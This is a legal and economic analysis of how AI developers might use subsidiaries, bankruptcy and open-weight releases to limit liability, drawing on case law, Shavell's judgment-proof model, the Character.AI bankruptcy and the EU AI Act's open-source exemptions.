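| Who sets the price? | Uber | The host | The developer | Whoever offers it |
| Can the company shut someone out? | Yes, drivers | No decisive say over which hosts take part | Yes, users | No, once they have a copy |
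| Could the service go on without the company? | Not with these drivers | Yes, through other channels | No | Yes |

A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers has at least as much control as Uber had, and a judge could use much the same reasoning to hold it responsible for the service. A developer that supplies its model to other businesses online falls between Uber and Airbnb, because its customers set their own prices but it can still cut them off. A developer that has published its model's weights has less continuing influence than Airbnb. A test based on decisive influence would probably not cover it, even though it made every important choice about the model before release. A rule would have to apply to the training or the publication to bind such a developer.

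Local officials could also put pressure on Uber because every ride needed a driver on a public road, a passenger at the kerb and a payment through the company's accounts. Nelson recalls that drivers in Utah faced tickets and heavy fines until Uber and Lyft met the state's requirements on background checks and insurance. A government has some of the same leverage over a company that sells chatbot subscriptions, which has paying customers and a bank account. But a published model needs no local staff, customers or payments, and people can go on running it after its developer has left the country or closed down.

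## Subsidiaries, thin capital and bankruptcy

Unlike Uber, which could always pay a judgment against it, some New York taxi owners half a century earlier deliberately held their cabs through companies that owned almost nothing else and so were judgment-proof. AI developers could do the same without moving abroad or finding a loophole in any AI statute.

### Ten companies with two cabs each

In the early 1960s, a New York taxi hit and severely injured John Walkovszky. The cab belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, which had two cabs and apparently carried only the $10,000 of insurance per cab that the law required. Walkovszky alleged that William Carlton held shares in Seon and nine similar companies, and that the ten shared finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. He sued all ten companies, the driver and Carlton.

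In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), limited liability protected Carlton's own property. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil", making owners pay their company's debts, to prevent fraud or achieve equity. But Judge Fuld, writing for the majority of the New York Court of Appeals, said that people may incorporate a business specifically to escape personal liability. Thousands of drivers each owned a single cab through a company with the same minimum insurance, and nobody called that fraud. Fuld saw no reason to treat a fleet differently because its owners had divided it among several companies. If the required $10,000 of insurance was too little, he thought, the legislature should raise it.

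Judge Keating dissented, arguing that Carlton had deliberately kept the companies short of capital and drained their income, knowing that a large fleet on the streets day and night was bound to hurt people. In his view, the legislature had set the insurance minimum for owners who could afford no more, and had not meant to shield a business that could have bought better cover out of its profits. He cited a California case in which a girl had drowned in a public pool. The company running the pool had leased it and had no substantial assets, and California's highest court regarded thin capital, combined with an active role in running the company, as a ground for personal liability.

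Fuld's opinion was more favourable to victims than its outcome suggests. He wrote that if the ten companies were really one business, the whole business would owe the damages. That was little help to Walkovszky, because the other companies owned only cabs, which were apparently mortgaged. To reach Carlton's house or savings, he had to show that Carlton was running the business as an individual, for example by moving personal money in and out of the companies as it suited him. Walkovszky rewrote his complaint, and the New York Appellate Division refused to dismiss it in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968). In an AI group, the shareholder with money is usually another company, so a claimant who could prove that parent and subsidiary were one business might reach the parent's funds without suing any individual.

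Proving grounds to pierce the corporate veil remains difficult. *To Pierce the Corporate Veil the Plaintiff Must Demonstrate* (New York Appellate Digest, 2025) summarises a case in which New York's highest court restated the test. The claimant must show that the owners completely dominated the company in the transaction at issue and used this domination to commit a fraud or wrong against the claimant. To judge control, courts consider whether the company had enough capital, whether it mixed its funds with its owners' or ignored corporate formalities, and whether it shared their directors, staff and offices (New York Appellate Digest, 2013). A subsidiary with little money but honest accounts, its own directors and proper minutes has a good chance of protecting its parent from liability.

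### How few assets lead to less care

The economist Steven Shavell explained why this matters before any accident happens. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models a firm that can make an accident less likely by taking precautions. Let x be the cost of the precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident, H the harm and A the firm's assets. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm, and cares only about average cost, chooses x to minimise

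x + p(x)H.

This is also the total cost to society, so the firm's choice is the right one for everybody. But a court can take no more than the firm has. If A is smaller than H, the firm minimises

x + p(x)A

and ignores all harm above A.

Suppose a model could cause $1 billion of harm, and a $5 million precaution would cut the probability from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

| | Firm with $1 billion or more | Firm with $100 million |
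|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the precaution | $10 million | $1 million |
| Expected payment with the precaution | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| Saving | $8 million | $0.8 million |
| Does the firm spend the $5 million? | Yes | No |

The precaution saves the firm 0.8 per cent of what it stands to lose, so it is worth more than $5 million only to a firm with more than $625 million to lose.

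A rich parent company can get the result in the right-hand column by moving the model into a subsidiary with $100 million. If the parent ran the model itself, it would spend $5 million on the precaution and expect to pay $2 million in damages, or $7 million in all. The subsidiary skips the precaution and expects to lose $1 million, so the parent gains $6 million. Victims would have received full compensation from the parent, but now they bear an expected loss of $9 million. The subsidiary will also take on projects that nobody should, because any project that earns more than $1 million is profitable for the subsidiary, while the true cost is at least $7 million even with the precaution.

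Veil piercing could correct this if courts did it often enough. In the example, they would have to make the parent pay in more than 58 per cent of cases before the precaution paid for itself. New York's test makes such a high rate unlikely for a properly run subsidiary.

Shavell finds the problem milder under negligence than under strict liability. A careful firm owes nothing under negligence, so the precaution removes the whole expected payment instead of four-fifths of it, and the break-even falls to $500 million. This assumes a court would recognise the precaution as part of reasonable care. The ranking also depends on Shavell treating precaution as effort that costs no money. When the firm pays for precautions in cash, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*.

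Thinly funded firms have little reason to buy insurance. If a firm can lose only $100 million but could cause $1 billion of harm, nine-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses it would never bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this weakens the firm's incentive to take care if insurers cannot observe how careful it is.

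A licensing rule that required the $5 million precaution would work equally well on a rich firm and a poor one, if the regulator knew which precaution to require. But the poor firm would still be too willing to enter the business, because it would expect to pay only $0.2 million of the remaining $2 million of expected harm. Shavell also suggests criminal penalties for people who have too little property to fear a lawsuit. In Spain, the prospect of such penalties seems to have changed Glovo's behaviour after fines had not.

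### Evidence from polluting industries

Nobody has measured any of this among AI developers. The best evidence comes from industries that handle toxic substances, where harm can also be large and slow to appear.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied work that can make people ill many years later. A large firm that expects claims over such illnesses could stop doing the dangerous work itself and buy the product from a small company, which may no longer exist when the workers fall ill. Liability rules in the United States changed in the early 1970s, so they ran a regression on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980. They linked the rule changes to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that spinning off dangerous work might be a significant problem.

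But they counted new small firms, not spin-offs. Small firms could have multiplied in those sectors for other reasons, such as a general move towards outsourcing, or safety regulators paying more attention to large plants. A later study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, made use of the different times at which American states adopted strict liability for pollution. It found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown. It also found that strict liability made toxic releases rarer and less severe, after adjusting for the possibility that states with more spills adopted it sooner. Strict liability therefore appears to have made industry safer overall, even if some firms avoided it.

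A 1998 Supreme Court ruling on who pays to clean up toxic sites provided a stronger test. Before the ruling, some federal appeal courts made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Others made the parent pay only if it had run the site itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court applied the narrower rule nationwide, giving parents in some regions protection that parents elsewhere already had. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared how emissions changed in the regions where the rule changed and those where it didn't.

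Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so differences between owners or industries are unlikely to explain the result. Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and processes. Output and employment did not measurably change, so higher production does not explain the extra pollution.

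Akey and Appel found that the effect was concentrated among the less solvent subsidiaries, and among parents that were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. This is close to what Shavell's model predicts, since a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Investors seem to have noticed, because shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1 per cent more than expected around the oral arguments.

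The plants report their own emissions to the government, so part of the increase could reflect a change in reporting. More importantly for organisational arbitrage, these companies already had their subsidiaries, so the study shows that a protected parent lets its subsidiary take less care, but not that parents create subsidiaries to gain the protection. Companies set up subsidiaries for many reasons, including tax, local law and joint ventures. The paper cites a count of more than 200,000 subsidiaries belonging to 17,731 listed firms in 52 countries.

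In newer research on the chemical industry, each extra layer of companies between a parent and a plant was associated with 39 per cent higher toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This correlation doesn't show that the layers made anyone careless, because a group with dangerous plants may have more layers simply because it is larger or grew by buying other companies.

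### Johnson & Johnson's talc companies

A company that already faces thousands of lawsuits can try to move them into a new company and put the new company into bankruptcy. In the United States this usually starts in Texas, where a company can legally split in two and choose which company gets each asset and debt. Lawyers call the split a "divisional merger" and the whole manoeuvre the "Texas two-step".

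In October 2021, about 38,000 people were suing Johnson & Johnson over claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer, which the company denies. That month, it divided its consumer-products subsidiary in two. One of the resulting companies kept the brands, while the other, LTL Management, took the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy within days. Bankruptcy automatically halts lawsuits against the company that files, and the judge extended this protection to Johnson & Johnson itself.

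The plan failed because LTL had too much money. To answer the charge that it was cheating claimants, Johnson & Johnson had promised, together with the consumer business, to fund LTL up to the value of that business, at least $61.5 billion. In January 2023 a federal appeal court held that a company with such backing was not in financial distress and did not belong in bankruptcy. LTL filed again that April, about two hours after the first case ended, with a less generous funding agreement and a settlement offer of $8.9 billion. A judge dismissed the second case in July for essentially the same reason. In September 2024 another new company, Red River Talc, filed in Texas with a plan that many claimants had already voted on. The judge there rejected it in March 2025 because the vote was flawed and the plan released other companies from claims without the claimants' proper consent. Johnson & Johnson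 then said it would return to fighting the cases in the ordinary courts.

The company had a reasonable argument for bankruptcy. Jury trials had given a few claimants enormous awards and others nothing, and a single settlement could have paid more people sooner. But its three attempts show the difficulty of deciding how much money the parent should give the new company. A court may find that a well-funded company is not in distress, but if the parent provides too little, creditors can attack the division as a fraudulent transfer, meaning one that moved property out of their reach for less than it was worth.

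The first two bankruptcies failed, but they stopped nearly all talc trials for almost two years. Judges elsewhere have been more lenient. Georgia-Pacific, a building-materials company, moved the asbestos claims against it into a new company called Bestwall in 2017, and Bestwall's bankruptcy was still holding up the claimants' lawsuits in 2025.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI ran an app on which users, including many teenagers, talked to chatbots that played fictional characters. In August 2024 it licensed its technology to Google, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left to work there. That October Megan Garcia sued the company, the founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families brought similar cases. On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware.

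Character.AI named lawsuits as one cause of its bankruptcy. It told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to support the business in its present form (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). But the company was also losing a lot of money on its product (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026), and it might well have failed even without the lawsuits.

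None of this is evidence of a plan to escape the families' claims. The Google deal came before Garcia sued. It also resembled deals that Microsoft and Amazon made with other AI start-ups that year, which commentators mostly explained as a quick way to hire a team without a merger review.

Whatever the motive, bankruptcy changes what the claimants can get. Their suits against the company stop, and they have to file claims in the bankruptcy instead. The company then sells its assets under the court's supervision. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes the sale as "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows. Someone injured before the sale therefore generally has a claim on the money it raises, but not against the buyer. Secured lenders and the professionals who run the bankruptcy are paid first. The buyer would still be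 liable for any harm the app causes under its own management.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.ai's app, brand and AI models at a bankruptcy auction with a bid worth over $32 million. Disney won a permanent licence to some of the technology, and certain other assets, for $20 million, as Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

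The two bids total about $52 million, and the company entered bankruptcy with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A few large awards to families could easily exceed whatever remains for them. The court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December 2026. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that state attorneys general had asked the court to deal with privacy and the protection of minors first. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18.

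Unlike Walkovszky, the families had a second defendant with plenty of money, Google. In 2025 a federal judge let Garcia's claims against Google go ahead, and in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with her and several other families. A bankruptcy normally halts suits only against the company that files, so people with unsettled claims may still be able to pursue Google if they can show that it shared responsibility.

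The result looks like organisational arbitrage, because the app continues under a new owner while the old claims stay with the bankrupt company. Many ordinary bankruptcies have the same result. Buyers pay more for a business without its past lawsuits, and a higher price leaves more money for all the creditors, including the families.

### Could a frontier laboratory do this?

A leading laboratory's value lies in its models, its staff and its computing power. The models are the easiest to separate because, unlike a chemical company's factory, they can be copied. A parent company could keep the original weights, give a copy to a subsidiary with little money, and let the subsidiary sell access to customers.

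The parent would still be the developer. If its researchers trained the model and decided which tests to run, a victim could sue the parent for its own negligence, or as the maker of a defective product, without piercing the corporate veil. Similarly, under the *Bestfoods* ruling, a parent that runs a toxic site itself has to pay for the clean-up.

To close that route, the subsidiary would have to train the model with its own researchers and make its own safety decisions. A cloud provider would be unlikely to rent it the computing power unless the parent guaranteed the bill, and that guarantee would protect the provider but not a stranger injured by the model. A laboratory could therefore satisfy every business partner with the power to bargain and still leave accident victims with a claim against a company that has no assets. No frontier developer is known to have done this. A developer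 that did would also have to explain to customers and regulators why it refused to accept liability for its own model.

Splitting the company could also help with licensing rules that apply only above a certain revenue, unless the rule counts affiliates together.

Limited liability may let a laboratory avoid paying for much of the very largest harms, even without setting up a subsidiary or having any bad intent. Much of its market value rests on expected future profits, and a catastrophe would destroy many of those expectations. Its staff can leave, and some of its chips belong to cloud companies. If a court could collect $50 billion after a disaster that cost $1 trillion, Shavell's model implies that the laboratory would count only a twentieth of the harm when deciding how careful to be.

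Thinly capitalised companies suit small developers better than large ones. A team that sells a companion app or a trading agent built on somebody else's model can pay its earnings out to the owners as they come in, leaving little in the company. If the app hurts someone, the owners can let the company fail and start another. A victim could ask a court to treat the new company as a continuation of the old one, but would have to pay for a second lawsuit without knowing whether the court would agree.

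## Open releases

A developer can also give its model away in an open release, publishing the weights so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all done this with large models, mostly for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Outside programmers improve the model, researchers can study it, and businesses value having a supplier that cannot later cut them off.

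An open release does not change the developer's legal form, ownership or location, so it is not organisational arbitrage on its own. But, like Uber's contracts, it affects the developer's role, and some rules are lighter for a developer that publishes a model than for one that sells it. A group could engage in arbitrage by reorganising to qualify for the lighter rules while keeping the income.

### What publication changes

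A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has a contract with each user, can charge for access, sees what people do with the model and can shut them out. It can lose all of this by publishing the model's weights. Someone who downloads the weights accepts a licence, but usually pays nothing, often gives no name and then runs the model on their own computer. If the model injures a bystander, the obvious defendant is whoever was running it. To hold the developer liable, the bystander has to explain why a company that never dealt with either of them should pay.

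Regulators also lose control of a model once its developer releases it openly. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand corrective measures from providers of general-purpose models, including recalling a model from the market, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer can remove a published model from its own website but cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded.

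Publishing a model for free does not take its developer outside the EU AI Act, because a provider can place a model on the market "whether for payment or free of charge". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository is the provider, not the repository's owner. But placing a model on the market also requires a commercial activity, so a hobbyist with no business behind the upload could argue that the provider's duties never applied. This argument matters most to volunteer groups.

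### The exemptions in the AI Act

The Act has separate exemptions for AI systems and AI models. A model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act.

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, fall under its list of prohibited practices, or are subject to its transparency rules, as chatbots and deepfake generators are. The remaining systems are those the Commission calls minimal-risk. The Act imposes almost no duties on these anyway, so the exemption relieves developers of very little.

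Articles 53(2) and 54(6) cover general-purpose models, and they do lift real duties. A provider that qualifies does not have to:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, ready for regulators;
- give documentation to businesses that want to build the model into their own systems; or
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

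To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data because, according to Recital 104 of the Act, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or how the developer complied with copyright law.

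The exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk, because under the same recital openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse their providers. This follows from the purpose of the exemptions, which is to accept one kind of transparency in place of another. Publishing the weights of a model that can plan cyberattacks lets outsiders study the danger, but it does not reduce that danger and also gives attackers the model.

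The exemption from appointing a representative could matter more than the exemption from paperwork. The representative is someone inside the EU whom the AI Office can address instead of a foreign provider. A foreign developer with an exempt model still needs a copyright policy and a data summary, but it doesn't have to appoint anyone in the EU to answer for those duties.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the three exemptions, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. It also did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

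The amendments banned AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this and systems that foreseeably do it without adequate safeguards. Open-source systems are not exempt from bans. But under recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the corrections a provider can reasonably be expected to make after people get round the safeguards depend partly on how it released the system. This is sensible, since a developer cannot correct copies it does not control, but it also means that a developer who gives up control may have less to do when something goes wrong.

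### What counts as free and open

The Commission's guidelines set out how it interprets these conditions. They do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation is final, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the exemption is lost. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

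- it allows only research or non-commercial use;
- it forbids people to pass the model on;
- it requires a further licence once a user's own service grows past a certain size;
- it requires separate commercial licences for particular uses.

A licence may require users to credit the developer or to share their versions on the same terms. It may also rule out uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups unfairly. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes this as the Commission opening the door to restrictive terms. A developer can therefore forbid the use of its model for building weapons without losing the exemption. It can also verify who downloads the model but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

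The model must also be free of monetisation, which covers more than charging a price. The Commission treats a release as monetised if academics use the model for free while businesses pay, if users have to buy support to get access, or if the model runs only on the provider's own site and the site charges or shows paid advertisements. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts, unless the data serves only to keep the model secure. A developer could therefore lose its exemption by using a download form that adds users to a sales mailing list. Optional paid services do not count if the model works fully without them, nor do dealings between microenterprises (the smallest category of business in EU law).

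The European Commission's guidelines are more generous than the Act on paid support. Under Recital 103 of the Act, a model is monetised if its developer charges for it or earns money from it in other ways, "including through the provision of technical support or other services". This wording has no exception for optional support. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not itself a rule, so a court could follow the Commission, but a developer that relies on the guidelines is taking a risk.

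### One release, four variants

Suppose a Canadian start-up trains a language model with 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) on 15 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, for a total of 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^24. This is above the 10^23 operations at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose, but below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The start-up offers the model in Europe as a business, and its duties depend on how it does so.

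| Duty | Free licence, optional paid support | Free licence with a cap on monthly users | Only on the start-up's paid platform | Free licence, but more than 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for businesses that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
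| Training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | No | Yes |

With *optional paid support*, the start-up qualifies under the guidelines but might not under recital 103. It could try to remove the doubt by moving the support business into a sister company, so that the company publishing the model earns nothing from support. This organisational arbitrage might not work, because the recital's test is whether anyone has monetised the model, with no stated requirement that the money go to the provider.

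The cap on monthly users disqualifies the start-up from the exemption, however high the cap is. Under Meta's licence for its Llama models, any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs a separate agreement. Only a handful of companies are that large, but the Commission gives this kind of threshold as an example of a disqualifying term.

A model that people can use only on the start-up's paid platform meets none of the conditions, even if the start-up markets it as "open". The weights are not public, nobody can modify or redistribute them, and users pay.

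A version with 150 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would take 1.35 × 10^25 operations and pass the systemic-risk threshold. The start-up would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. It could argue that the model is not among the most capable, but its duties would continue unless the Commission agreed. The Commission does not accept safeguards as proof that a model poses no systemic risk. Some of these duties also suit open weights poorly. A developer has to report serious incidents even when other people run the model and the developer cannot monitor it, and protecting weights from theft makes little sense once anyone can download them.

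These differences give the start-up only a modest reason to publish. It would avoid preparing two sets of documents and paying for a representative, but it would give up the exclusive use of its main asset. Meta kept its user cap in Llama 4, released in April 2025, after the Act had become law. It apparently valued the cap more than the exemption, though it is only one company and acted before the guidelines appeared. A developer that was going to publish anyway has more reason to adjust its licence to qualify, which is probably what the legislators hoped for.

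### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider

People who download a model often fine-tune it, training it further on their own data. The AI Act does not specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. In the Commission's view, it does when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a practical sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

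The criterion is easier to picture in terms of text. If the original training used D tokens and the fine-tuning uses d tokens, and both adjust all N parameters, then

(6 × N × d) / (6 × N × D) = d / D.

The model's size is the same in the original and further training, so the two can be compared by counting tokens. Someone would have to train the start-up's model on more than 5 trillion further tokens to become the provider of the modified version. Fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing dangerous requests might need 10 million tokens, or one 1.5-millionth of the number used in the original training.

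Therefore, hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model will become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as deliberate, because it lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. Those who do become providers generally have to document only their own changes, but anyone who becomes a provider by fine-tuning a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for such models.

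The drawback is that a modification can take very little computation and still make a model far more harmful, for example by removing its safeguards. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But someone who checked the figure before making such a modification would reasonably conclude that it would not make them a provider.

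The criterion also gives a developer little chance to shed its own duties. It applies only to someone who is distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf, so a subsidiary that did the final training on its parent's instructions would not take over the parent's role. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and sells it under its own brand becomes the provider of that AI system, even if it never becomes the provider of the model. That business must then tell users that they are talking to a machine.

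### Product liability in the EU

The open-source exclusion in EU product liability law is worth much more to a developer than the exemptions in the AI Act. The updated liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), count software as a product, but Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older models stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

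The test is whether the supply was commercial, and a commercial supply can be free of charge. Under Recital 14, uploading software to an open repository is non-commercial unless it forms part of a business. Supply is commercial if it is made in exchange for a price, or for personal data used for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company publishes a model for free to win customers for its cloud service, a court could easily find that it acted in the course of its business.

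A release can therefore pass the AI Act's test but fail this one. The Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law. If the Canadian start-up publishes its model under a free licence and sells optional support, it probably escapes the documentation duties, but it may still be strictly liable if the model injures someone. An "as is" licence that disclaims all liability does not help, because Article 15 bars manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person.

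A developer might also argue that a bare file of weights is not a product, because Recital 13 excludes mere information and gives the source code of software as an example. But weights resemble a finished program more than source code, because widely available software can run a model from them. A victim would also argue that the directive was meant to cover AI.

Suppose a university group publishes a model with no business purpose, and a company builds it into a toy that then tells a child to do something dangerous. Under Article 8, the toy's manufacturer is liable for a defective component it integrated into its product, and recital 15 applies this to free software. The parents can claim from the toy company but not from the university group. The toy company may be the better defendant anyway, since it sold the product and probably has insurance. If the model had come from a commercial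 developer, the parents could claim the whole sum from either company.

The toy company may then want to recover its money from the model's developer. Article 12 allows a small software developer to have customers waive the right to do this in a contract. The developer's size includes its linked and partner companies, so a large group cannot use the waiver by putting its model into a tiny subsidiary.

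Fine-tuners face a different test under product liability law than under the AI Act. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. If no product safety rule sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. A company that strips out a model's safeguards and sells the result could meet this definition after a few hours of training and still fall far below the AI Act's one-third criterion, whereas an amateur who gives the same version away would meet neither test.

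Even a commercial developer can limit its exposure by publishing its model's weights. A manufacturer that still controls its product is liable if it fails to supply necessary safety updates, but one that has given up control can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose afterwards. A chatbot company keeps control for as long as it runs the service. A developer that publishes weights could argue that it gave up control at release, though a victim would answer that the developer can still publish an improved version.

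The third premise of the argument for arbitrage is that the developer keeps the activity and its rewards after the change. This does not hold for the free software exclusion, because a developer qualifies by giving up the commercial activity, and most companies train models to make money. The exclusion would allow arbitrage only if one entity could publish the model "non-commercially" while another earned money from it. No court has yet decided such a case under the new rules.

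### Published weights in American courts

American negligence law does not require a sale or a contract, and it applies to publishing a model as it does to other conduct. A victim could argue that the developer tested the model too little or should not have released it.

Causation is the main difficulty, because other people's decisions come between the release and the harm. Courts often hold that a stranger's crime breaks the chain of causation. But under the second *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, it does not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If a developer released a model after its own tests showed that the model could write working malware, a victim could use those results against the developer. A developer that never ran the tests would leave less evidence, although the failure to test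 might itself be negligent. Negligence law also usually does not compensate victims who have lost only money.

Strict product liability applies to businesses that sell "or otherwise distribute" products. Under the third *Restatement* on product liability, a business can distribute a product without selling it, for example by handing it out to promote another commercial activity. A cloud company that publishes a model to attract customers might therefore count as a distributor, while a university laboratory probably would not. State laws vary, though, and some attach liability to a "seller".

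Whether weights are a product is less certain. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. A federal appeal court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software which fails to work as designed might be one. The judge in the *Garcia* case allowed a product liability claim over the design of a finished app. A file of weights has no interface and no intended user, so a developer that published only the weights could argue that whoever built the app made the product.

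Developers may also argue that publishing weights is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. They can draw on disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software and counted posting it online as export. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), an appeal panel held by two to one that this requirement unconstitutionally restrained the publication of source code, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

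The free-speech argument is weaker for weights than for source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and understand what they express, as programmers can with code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeal court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it conveyed. A government could defend a rule on dangerous models in the same way. But researchers learn from published weights by experimenting on them, and a court might regard this as an exchange of ideas.

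The free-speech argument threatens licensing rules more than liability rules. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication, but they sometimes let people sue a publisher afterwards. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeal court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and few AI developers would concede anything like that.

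The frontier laws of California and New York contain no exemption for open weights. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. A developer that releases the weights of such a model must therefore publish a transparency report by the time of release. The heaviest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The Canadian start-up escapes this law because its model is too small, whether or not it releases the weights.

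### The charge of open-washing

Critics accuse some companies of "open-washing", which means claiming the reputation and legal advantages of open source without really being open. Yew and colleagues predict that firms will use the AI Act's exemptions anti-competitively while keeping important details secret. The accusation covers two practices, which the Act treats very differently.

Some companies call a model "open source" although its licence restricts who may use it or for what. The Commission's tests deal with this fairly well, since a model loses the exemption if its licence caps the number of users, limits use to research or includes a paid commercial tier. The company can still get good publicity from the label, but it has to write the documentation that the exemption would have waived.

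Other companies publish the weights under a genuinely free licence but keep the training data and much of the training method secret. The Act accepts this. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, finds that the Act's wording interprets open source narrowly for AI. Traditional open-source software comes with its source code, so anyone can rebuild and check the program. With only the weights, people can run and adapt a model but cannot rebuild it or see what data it was trained on. The compulsory summary of the training data provides only some of this missing information.

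The exemptions also disadvantage businesses that build on these models. A firm that makes recruitment software, for example, has its own duties under the Act, and to meet them it needs to know how the model behind its product performs. The provider of an exempt model does not have to send the firm full documentation. The provider must publish the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements, but can leave out much of how it trained and tested the model.

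One defence of the exemptions is that the EU created them deliberately, after an open debate. During the negotiations over the Act, a group of commercial and nonprofit organisations published an appeal through EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. They asked legislators to clarify that developing open-source components together and sharing them in public repositories would not bring developers under the Act. The Act gave them less than this, because it still requires the copyright policy and the data summary. A company that uses an exemption as its drafters intended has not defeated the law's purpose, so it does not meet Yew and colleagues' definition of avoision.

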